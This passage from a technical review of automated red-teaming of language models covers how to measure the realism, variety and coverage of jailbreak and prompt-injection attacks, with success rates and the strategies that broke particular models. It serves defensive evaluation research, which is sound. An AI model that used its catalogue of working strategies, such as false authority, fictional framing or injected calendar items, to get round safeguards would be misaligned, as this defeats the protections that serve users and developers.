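Wallace and colleagues are less strict about what the attacker can know. Someone who plants text on a web page can rarely test drafts and study the defender's responses, as GPT-Red could during training. They could still plant the finished attack but might have much more trouble finding it. So GPT-Red's success rate is a better guide to what is possible than to what a typical outsider would achieve.

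### Measuring how natural an attack is

AdvGame keeps its attacks readable with a KL penalty, which penalizes the attacker for diverging from a reference model. The penalty also makes the search easier by narrowing it to ordinary language. But language models don't write like their users, so a readable attack may still be unrealistic. GPT-Red adds a check that rejects jailbreaks unless they look like plausible user conversations.

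Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, instead compare attacks with real prompts. Their work, done mostly at Meta, starts from perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model π predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log π(next token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They then defined

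fidelity = perplexity of real prompts / perplexity of attacks

and averaged this over 14 categories of harm. If real prompts have a perplexity of 20 and the attacks have one of 40, fidelity is 0.5.

A higher score doesn't always mean more realistic attacks. Let q be the attacker's distribution over attacks and π the model of real prompts. The average of −log π(x) over the attacks is

E[−log π(x)] = H(q) + KL(q‖π)

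Here KL(q‖π) measures how far the attacks are from real prompts, and H(q) is the attacker's entropy. For attacks of similar length, a lower sum of the two means higher fidelity, so an attacker can raise its fidelity by becoming more realistic or less varied. A single bland, predictable attack could even score above 1.

Hu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to attack Llama 3.1 8B, using DPO on pairs of better and worse attacks. To improve fidelity, they added pairs in which both attacks worked but one had a lower perplexity. As with CoFiBreak's variety rewards, realism counted only for attacks that worked. To improve variety, they removed near-duplicates from the training pairs.

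| Attacker | Categories covered, out of 14 | Attacks that succeed | Distinct topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Success and variety | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Success and fidelity | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| All three | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

An attack succeeds only if all five of the defender's sampled replies are unsafe, and a category counts as covered if more than 10% of the attacks in it succeed. The number of topics is an average across categories, based on up to 1,000 successful attacks in each.

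Training for success alone made the attacks less natural. Adding the fidelity pairs reversed this but lowered the success rate by about five percentage points and reduced variety somewhat, as the equation above would suggest. The attacker trained for all three aims still beat the untrained one on every measure, so a developer can make progress on several aims at once, though the trade-off limits how far.

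Steering an untrained attacker was much less efficient. Hu and colleagues mixed the user model's next-token probabilities into the attacker's. At a weight of 20%, fidelity rose only to 0.498, while the success rate fell from 21.1% to 12.6%.

They suggest prioritizing coverage when looking for risks, variety when producing training data, and fidelity when estimating how often a product will fail with real users. That estimate depends heavily on the prompts used to measure fidelity. The ShareGPT data are in English, so a developer whose users write differently would need to collect other prompts.

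### Failures that ordinary prompts trigger

In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), Transluce, the laboratory behind the investigators described earlier, looked for failures that can occur without an adversary. According to a profile of the laboratory on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce used reinforcement learning to train attackers to write realistic prompts that bring out specified behaviours in open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

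Many of these behaviours are so rare that the attacker almost never earns a reward. If a prompt triggers a behaviour in one reply in 10,000, 16 sampled replies will all miss it 99.8% of the time. With a prompt that triggers it ten times as often, all 16 will still miss it 98% of the time, so the reward rarely distinguishes the two prompts.

In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk by Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann, the solution is to sample replies from a separate proposal model and use them to calculate a lower bound on how strongly a prompt leads to the behaviour. Transluce calls this the propensity bound, or PRBO. The general idea comes from importance sampling. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the defender gives reply y to prompt x, f(y) a score for how fully y shows the behaviour, and q(y) the probability that the proposal model writes y. Then

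log Σ p(y | x) f(y) ≥ E[log p(y | x) + log f(y) − log q(y)]

where the sum is over all replies and E averages over replies from q. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The proposal model can write replies that show the behaviour every time, and the defender's own probabilities reveal how close it is to giving them. A prompt that makes those replies ten times more likely raises the bound by log 10, or about 2.3, even if sampling the defender would never have produced one.

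PRBO makes rare failures easier to find, but it isn't what makes the prompts realistic. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) found that PRBO did well when one attacker trained on many behaviours but struggled when each attacker trained on a single difficult one. Against Gemma 4 31B, it succeeded on only one of four such behaviours, and only when the defender didn't reason before answering. The paper's own method succeeded on all four.

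WeirdChat, Transluce's 2026 catalogue, contains more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open models, each of which a single user prompt can trigger. In one harmless case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Some behaviours appear in 1% of replies to their prompts and others in nearly all. How often users will meet a behaviour also depends on how often anyone sends such a prompt, and even a natural-looking prompt can be extremely rare.

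*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for types of query, rather than individual prompts, that are likely to make a model violate its intended character in deployment. A type of query is more likely to come up in ordinary use than any one wording of it.

### When a realism filter hides a weakness

Malicious users don't have to write naturally. They can paste in a string a program found, put a request into code or copy a strange prompt from a forum. A filter that removes such attacks makes the defender look safer than it is.

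AdvGame shows how large the difference can be. The table gives the success rates of PAIR, GCG and TAP before and after AdvGame's training. TAP revises readable attacks much as PAIR does.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (readable) | 45.0% → 7.2% | 42.5% → 9.1% |
| TAP (readable) | 48.8% → 10.0% | 49.0% → 12.8% |
| GCG (often unreadable) | 61.6% → 25.3% | 42.8% → 24.4% |

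Training against readable attacks eliminated only 59% of GCG's successes on Qwen and 43% on Llama, compared with 74% to 84% of the readable attacks' successes. An evaluation with a realism filter would have reported a failure rate of 7% to 13% and missed the 25% rate under GCG. Some of the gap may come from GCG's access to the defender's weights rather than its strange text, since PAIR and TAP use only the defender's replies.

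Paulus and colleagues leave out unreadable attacks, reasoning that a separate classifier can detect them by their high perplexity. That is reasonable if the finished product includes such a classifier. The developer should then test the model and classifier together, because a classifier strict enough to catch every strange string might also block computer code or messages full of typos.

Coded text can be a serious threat too. Earlier work on simulated robots and Go programs showed that a strange attack can expose a real flaw. Hu and colleagues report that Bijection, an attack that disguises requests in an invented code, succeeded 91% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, while PAIR succeeded 3% of the time. But their own readable attacks reached 96%, so a strong attacker may lose little by writing naturally.

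A developer therefore has to choose an adversary before deciding what counts as realistic:

| Assumed adversary | What they control | Suitable test of realism |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user with no bad intent | Their own messages | Similarity to real prompts |
| A user trying to misuse a chatbot | Their own messages, with many retries | None on style; the reply must achieve the intent |
| An outsider planting an injection | One web page, email or file | The attack fits where the outsider could put it |
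| Someone with a copy of the model's weights | The messages and a search program | None on style; any string counts |

The same string of symbols is irrelevant to the bakery's ordinary customers but a real danger if someone is trying to steal the recipe. A developer can keep such attacks, label each one with the adversaries who could use it, and calculate a separate success rate for each adversary. During training, the objective should penalize unnatural text only if the assumed adversary would write naturally.

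## How much of the failure space has an attacker covered?

Nobody can yet measure what share of a defender's failure space an attacker has covered, because there is no complete list of the failures. The attacker's success rate doesn't show how much it has covered, but developers can count the kinds of failure it has found and estimate how many more it would find if it kept going. They can also compare its results with those of people or other attackers to see what it missed.

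### Two attackers with the same success rate

Suppose a chatbot has at least five weaknesses, each open to a different strategy. Two attackers make 100 attacks each, with these successes:

| Strategy | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 60 | 15 |
| Gradual escalation | 0 | 14 |
| Coded text | 0 | 12 |
| False authority | 0 | 11 |
| Change of output format | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

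Both attackers have an ASR@1 of 60%. If they also succeed equally often on each intent, their ASR@k is the same for every k. But A has found only the role-play weakness, while B has found all five weaknesses. If the developer fixes the role-play weakness, A's success rate falls to 0% and B's to 45%. A developer who had only attacker A would conclude that the chatbot was safe.

### Embedding distance mostly measures topic

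Many of the studies described so far measure the variety of attacks by the distance between their embeddings. Song and colleagues tested what affects this distance. They had a language model write attacks that combined 50 intents from AdvBench with strategies from two published lists, then embedded the attacks with two models. The table shows the average similarity between pairs of attacks.

| Strategy list, embedding model | Same intent, same strategy | Same intent, different strategy | Different intent, same strategy |
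|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu, Qwen3 | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| Déjà Vu, OpenAI | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP, Qwen3 | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP, OpenAI | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

Changing the strategy lowered similarity by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing the intent lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. Raw distance between attacks therefore mostly measures differences in intent.

Differences in intent can hide an almost complete collapse in the diversity of attacks. ADV-LLM, an attacker from 2024, had an average distance of 0.305 between its attacks on AdvBench, not far below the 0.372 of Song and colleagues' own attacker, CoFiBreak. When they removed the intent from the embeddings, CoFiBreak still scored 0.363, but ADV-LLM scored 0.004 because it was using nearly the same attack for every intent. Pooling attacks on different intents makes the problem worse, because most pairs then differ in intent.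 With ten attacks on each of ten intents, 4,500 of the 4,950 pairs do.

Comparing only attacks on the same intent avoids most of this problem. Tava used this comparison to measure how much spread an attacker had kept. ADV-LLM scores 0.068 when attacks are compared this way, about a quarter of CoFiBreak's score. However, an attacker that reuses the same ten templates for every intent would still look varied.

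Damianakis and Psounis removed the intent another way, by replacing the goal and any names or addresses with placeholders before embedding the text. Even then, the ranking depended on the embedding model. With one model, the broadest version of their attacker AutoPI averaged a distance of 0.47, slightly above the 0.45 for PIMiner, a rival that builds a library of strategies. With another model, PIMiner led with 0.53, and AutoPI scored at most 0.50. These distances don't measure how many weaknesses the attacks exposed.

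### Counting strategies

Counting the strategies in successful attacks gives a more useful answer. Song and colleagues used a published list of 397 fine-grained strategies, separate from the seven broad ones in CoFiBreak's reward. For each turn of a successful conversation, a program found the 20 closest strategies on the list, and GPT-4o-mini selected those that applied, quoting the turn as evidence. They counted each strategy only once per conversation.

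An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new strategy, so comparing totals would partly measure success again. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in samples of different sizes, and they solve it by rarefaction, which estimates how many species a smaller sample would have contained. If an attacker has N successes, of which n_k use strategy k, the expected number of strategies in n randomly chosen successes is

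Σ [1 − C(N − n_k, n) / C(N, n)]

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n successes from N, and the fraction is the chance that the sample misses strategy k. For example, if 5 of 100 successes use a strategy, a random sample of 20 successes misses it 32% of the time, so the strategy adds 0.68 to the expected count.

Song and colleagues approximated this by putting each attacker's successes in random order 80 times and averaging the running count of strategies. At equal numbers of successes, CoFiBreak had used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA on GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also used more strategies than the four other attackers. But two of those write only a single message, which leaves less room for different strategies than a conversation of several turns. The count also treats similar entries on the list as separate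 strategies, and includes strategies that may not have helped the attack succeed.

### Counting consequences and places

A strategy is only one part of a failure. For a company whose assistant reads email, it also matters what the assistant did wrong and where the malicious text was. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt-injection system from Google that counts distinct triples of consequence, method and environment. For example, an agent might send a private file to a stranger (consequence) because of a fake action item (method) in a calendar (environment). A triple counts as found after one successful test.

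ASPIRE uses prompted language models instead of a trained attacker. One part of the system explores new triples, and another verifies and extends promising ones. He and colleagues tested the parts separately and together:

| Version | Tests that succeed | Distinct triples found |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Exploring only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploiting version had a higher success rate than the exploring one but found fewer than a third as many triples. The two measures can also rank defences differently. On AgentDojo, MELON lowered ASPIRE's success rate from 52.4% to 51.0%, while PI-Guard lowered it to 42.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis report that MELON eliminated 18.8% of the triples and PI-Guard 12.5%.

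Triples can exaggerate how many separate weaknesses there are. If one method works for five consequences in four environments, it produces 20 triples, although a single repair might fix them all. He and colleagues therefore also measure how evenly the triples are spread over the K kinds of method, and separately over the kinds of consequence:

evenness = −Σ p_k log p_k / log K

Here p_k is the share of triples that belong to kind k. Evenness is 1 when every kind is equally common and 0 when only one kind occurs. Across four models running ASPIRE, evenness over methods stayed between 0.77 and 0.79, but evenness over consequences ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. An attacker can vary its methods and still cause the same few kinds of harm.

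An attacker with a single strategy could in principle achieve full coverage on the measure that Hu and colleagues propose for jailbreaks. In its full form, the measure counts each of 14 kinds of harm separately in eight languages, giving 112 cells. The attacker must succeed more than 10% of the time in a cell to cover it, which makes a lucky success unlikely to count, but it can use the same strategy in every cell.

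### Measuring coverage against a fixed list

Damianakis and Psounis measure coverage of the published list that AutoPI searches, which has 34 injection techniques in six classes. Three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful attack from its text alone, and a technique usually counts if two of them agree. Because the list is fixed, coverage can be expressed as a fraction instead of a count.

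They ran AutoPI in two ways against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo. One version refines a known attack, and the other tries every narrower technique on the list. They compared both with PIMiner and the trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill*:

| Attacker | Scenarios broken at equal cost | Techniques covered, out of 34 | Techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Climbing the Hill* | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |
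| AutoPI, refining one attack | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| AutoPI, trying every technique | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |

The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* broke about twice as many scenarios as the broad version of AutoPI but covered ten fewer techniques, even though its techniques were counted over a longer run. More than 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority.

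The broad version has an advantage because it searches the same list that Damianakis and Psounis use to score it. The labellers didn't know which technique AutoPI had intended, and they found the intended narrower technique in only 73% of its successes, but this doesn't remove the advantage. Measured by embedding distance, AutoPI and PIMiner were nearly level.

The last column suggests that most of the difference comes from later successes. After 98 successes, the broad version leads PIMiner by only 2.5 techniques. PIMiner's remaining successes then add fewer than two techniques, while AutoPI's add about eight. In a sample of only eight successes, PIMiner leads AutoPI by 14.3 techniques to 10.1, because it combines more techniques in each attack. Because the lead depends on sample size, it is safer to compare the whole curves than a single point.

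The defender may still be vulnerable to an uncovered technique. AutoPI stops at its first success in each scenario, so it may never have tried the technique where it would have worked.

### Different models fail under different strategies

Song and colleagues also looked at which of the 397 strategies appeared most often in successful attacks on each model. On GPT-5-mini, the most common was hiding the request in a fictional context. On Claude Opus 4.6, the most common were asking for instructions step by step and pressing for specific details. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared many of Claude's weaknesses but was more vulnerable to requests that stated their illegal purpose. All three models received the same attacks, so the differences don't come from the attacker changing its approach. The ten most common strategies made up only about half of all uses on each model.

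CoFiBreak trained only against Llama, so strategies that fail on Llama but work on Claude would tend to disappear during training. Replaying its attacks on Claude shows which of Llama's weaknesses Claude shares, but it is a poor way to find weaknesses that only Claude has.

Damianakis and Psounis express the risk of such gaps as an inequality. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which a defender survives a strong attacker that uses only techniques from class c. An evaluation that tries some classes S out of all classes C can report only the weakest result it saw, and

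min over S of R_c ≥ min over C of R_c

If a defender survives 90% and 85% of scenarios under the two attack classes an attacker uses, but 40% under a third class the attacker never tries, the reported survival rate is 85%.

Coverage is hardest to measure on robust models. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the broad version of AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios, and its successes covered nine techniques. The other attackers had four to six successes each. All four of one attacker's successes used the same text, the malicious instruction alone. With so few successes, a low technique count may mean that the defender has few weaknesses or that the attackers haven't found them.

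### Estimating what the attacker has yet to show

A developer also needs to know whether running the attacker for longer would reveal more failures. Software testers ask the same question about fuzzers, programs that send huge numbers of generated inputs to other software. *STADS* (2018) treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and uses the Good–Turing estimator to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new one.

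*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the estimator as the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If 12 strategies each appear exactly once in 100 successful attacks, about 12% of further successes should use a new strategy.

To see why, take one success out of the 100 at random and treat it as the next one. It shows a new strategy only if none of the other 99 uses the same one, which is true of 12 successes. The algebra is short too. Let p_k be the chance that a success uses strategy k. After n successes, the chance that the next one shows an unseen strategy is, on average,

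Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^n

In a sample of n + 1 successes, the expected number of strategies seen exactly once is Σ (n + 1) p_k (1 − p_k)^n. Dividing by n + 1 gives the chance above, an identity that *Forking* (2026) also sets out. We can therefore estimate that chance by counting the strategies seen once, without knowing how many strategies exist in total.

The calculation assumes that each success uses one strategy. If a success can use several, as in Song and colleagues' counts, 12/100 estimates the average number of new strategies per success, and the chance that a success uses at least one new strategy may be lower.

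The estimate is also rough for small samples. *STADS* cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n, which for 100 successes guarantees only that the typical error is below ten percentage points. The estimate doesn't give the number of unseen strategies either. A 12% chance that the next success uses a new strategy could come from 12 unseen strategies that each appear in 1% of successes, or from 1,200 that each appear in 0.01%.

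Looking further ahead is harder. If f_i strategies have appeared exactly i times in n successes, the Good–Toulmin estimator gives the chance of a new strategy after m more successes as

(1/n) Σ (−m/n)^(i−1) i f_i

Suppose that 12 strategies appear once in the 100 successes, 6 appear twice, 4 three times and 2 four times, and one common strategy accounts for the rest. After another 50 successes, the estimate is (12 − 6 + 3 − 1)/100, or 8%. After another 300, the first four terms alone add up to −132%, which can't be a probability. *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) explains that the alternating signs cause such results when m is large compared with n.

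The estimated chance that the next success uses a new strategy depends on how finely the developer divides strategies. With seven broad strategies, it may be that none appears exactly once in 100 successes, which gives an estimate of 0%. If every different wording counts as a new strategy, all 100 successes may be unique, which gives 100%. Labelling errors also affect the estimate, because a wrong label that appears once is counted as a new strategy.

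An even bigger limitation is that Good–Turing covers only what this attacker would find. In the table of two invented attackers, neither A nor B has a strategy with exactly one success, so the estimate is 0% for both. That may be right for each, because A will probably keep using role-play. But A has missed at least four weaknesses, and a fully collapsed attacker will always seem to have found everything by this measure. The estimate also assumes that successes are independent samples from an unchanging attacker, so a developer should calculate it from a frozen checkpoint.

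### Checking against other attackers

A different attacker can reveal what the first one missed. In Damianakis and Psounis's experiment, the broad version of AutoPI covered 31 techniques and its three rivals together covered 28, with 25 in common. AutoPI had therefore missed three techniques that worked, and the rivals had missed six.

Overlap can also be used to estimate the total number of techniques. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same calculation here gives 31 × 28 / 25, or about 34.7 techniques. This is close to the 34 on the list, all of which worked for at least one attacker. But the calculation assumes that the attackers find techniques independently. If two attackers both find only the easiest strategy, it gives 1 × 1 / 1 = 1, as if each had found every strategy there is.

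Evidence from software suggests that people searching independently can find very few of the same flaws. *SoK* (2026) cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) each year. Researchers disagree about whether finding flaws eventually leaves fewer to find. One study found no clear decline in mature software, while another found a decline in the OpenBSD operating system after years of audits. A long list of known failures is therefore not good evidence that few remain.

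Human attackers are a useful check because they don't share the automated attacker's training. But the comparison has to record which kinds of failure each side found. GPT-Red broke far more competition scenarios than the human contestants did, but the contestants may still have used strategies it never tried. Fixed benchmarks are a weaker check because the agent benchmarks researchers usually use to evaluate defences cover only two to four of the six classes on AutoPI's list.

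A developer can also hold back some kinds of attack, train the defender on what the attacker found, and test the defender on the kinds held back. In a case that Damianakis and Psounis cite, adding attacks that clustered on two templates to the training data raised the success rate of an unseen attack family from 25.7% to 30.7%. A result like this shows that the attacker's output didn't prepare the defender for that family, even if the attacker looked strong on every other measure. But a good result doesn't show that the defender can resist kinds of attack that nobody thought to hold back.

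### Forecasting rare failures

Some failures are too rare for any of these counts to include. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast them from near misses. For each query, they measure the probability p that the defender's reply shows the bad behaviour, even if no sampled reply does. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and find that, among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

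The straight line means that −log p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose it falls from 12 to 8 between 100 and 1,000 queries. Multiplying by two thirds at each further step gives:

| Number of queries | −log p for the worst query | Chance of failure on that query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
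| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.6 | 2.9% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.4 | 9.3% |

A test with 1,000 queries and one reply to each would probably show no failures, but the forecast predicts a serious one at a larger scale. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also used forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attacks. The forecasts were right about which was better 63% of the time, and 79% when the difference was large.

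For rare behaviours, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the compute needed to measure p by sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of the defender and correcting for the change. The method estimates the risk of a given query but does not find queries to test.

The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as those the defender will meet in use. Real adversaries change their queries in response to the defender, and Jones and colleagues didn't test such shifts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method tends to underestimate risk when the sample lacks a rare, dangerous kind of input. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all 11 models tested.

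They argue that no forecasting method can solve this if a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. So they train the defender to make its common failures predict its rare ones. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60. A developer who can't change the defender can use a sample from a collapsed attacker only to forecast more attacks of the same kind.

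### The missing total

No method yet measures the share of the whole failure space that an attacker has reached. A fixed list of failure types gives a total, but only for the types somebody has named. Xun and colleagues had close to a true total in PosteriorBench because they could search a billion replies to fixed prompts. The total is harder to estimate for attacks because the prompts can vary without limit.

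A developer could measure coverage against a known total by planting, say, 20 different weaknesses in a copy of the defender and counting how many the attacker finds. That rate would apply to the original defender only if natural weaknesses were about as hard to find as planted ones, and nobody knows whether they are. Existing counts also aren't weighted by harm, so a trivial kind of failure can add as much coverage as a catastrophic one.
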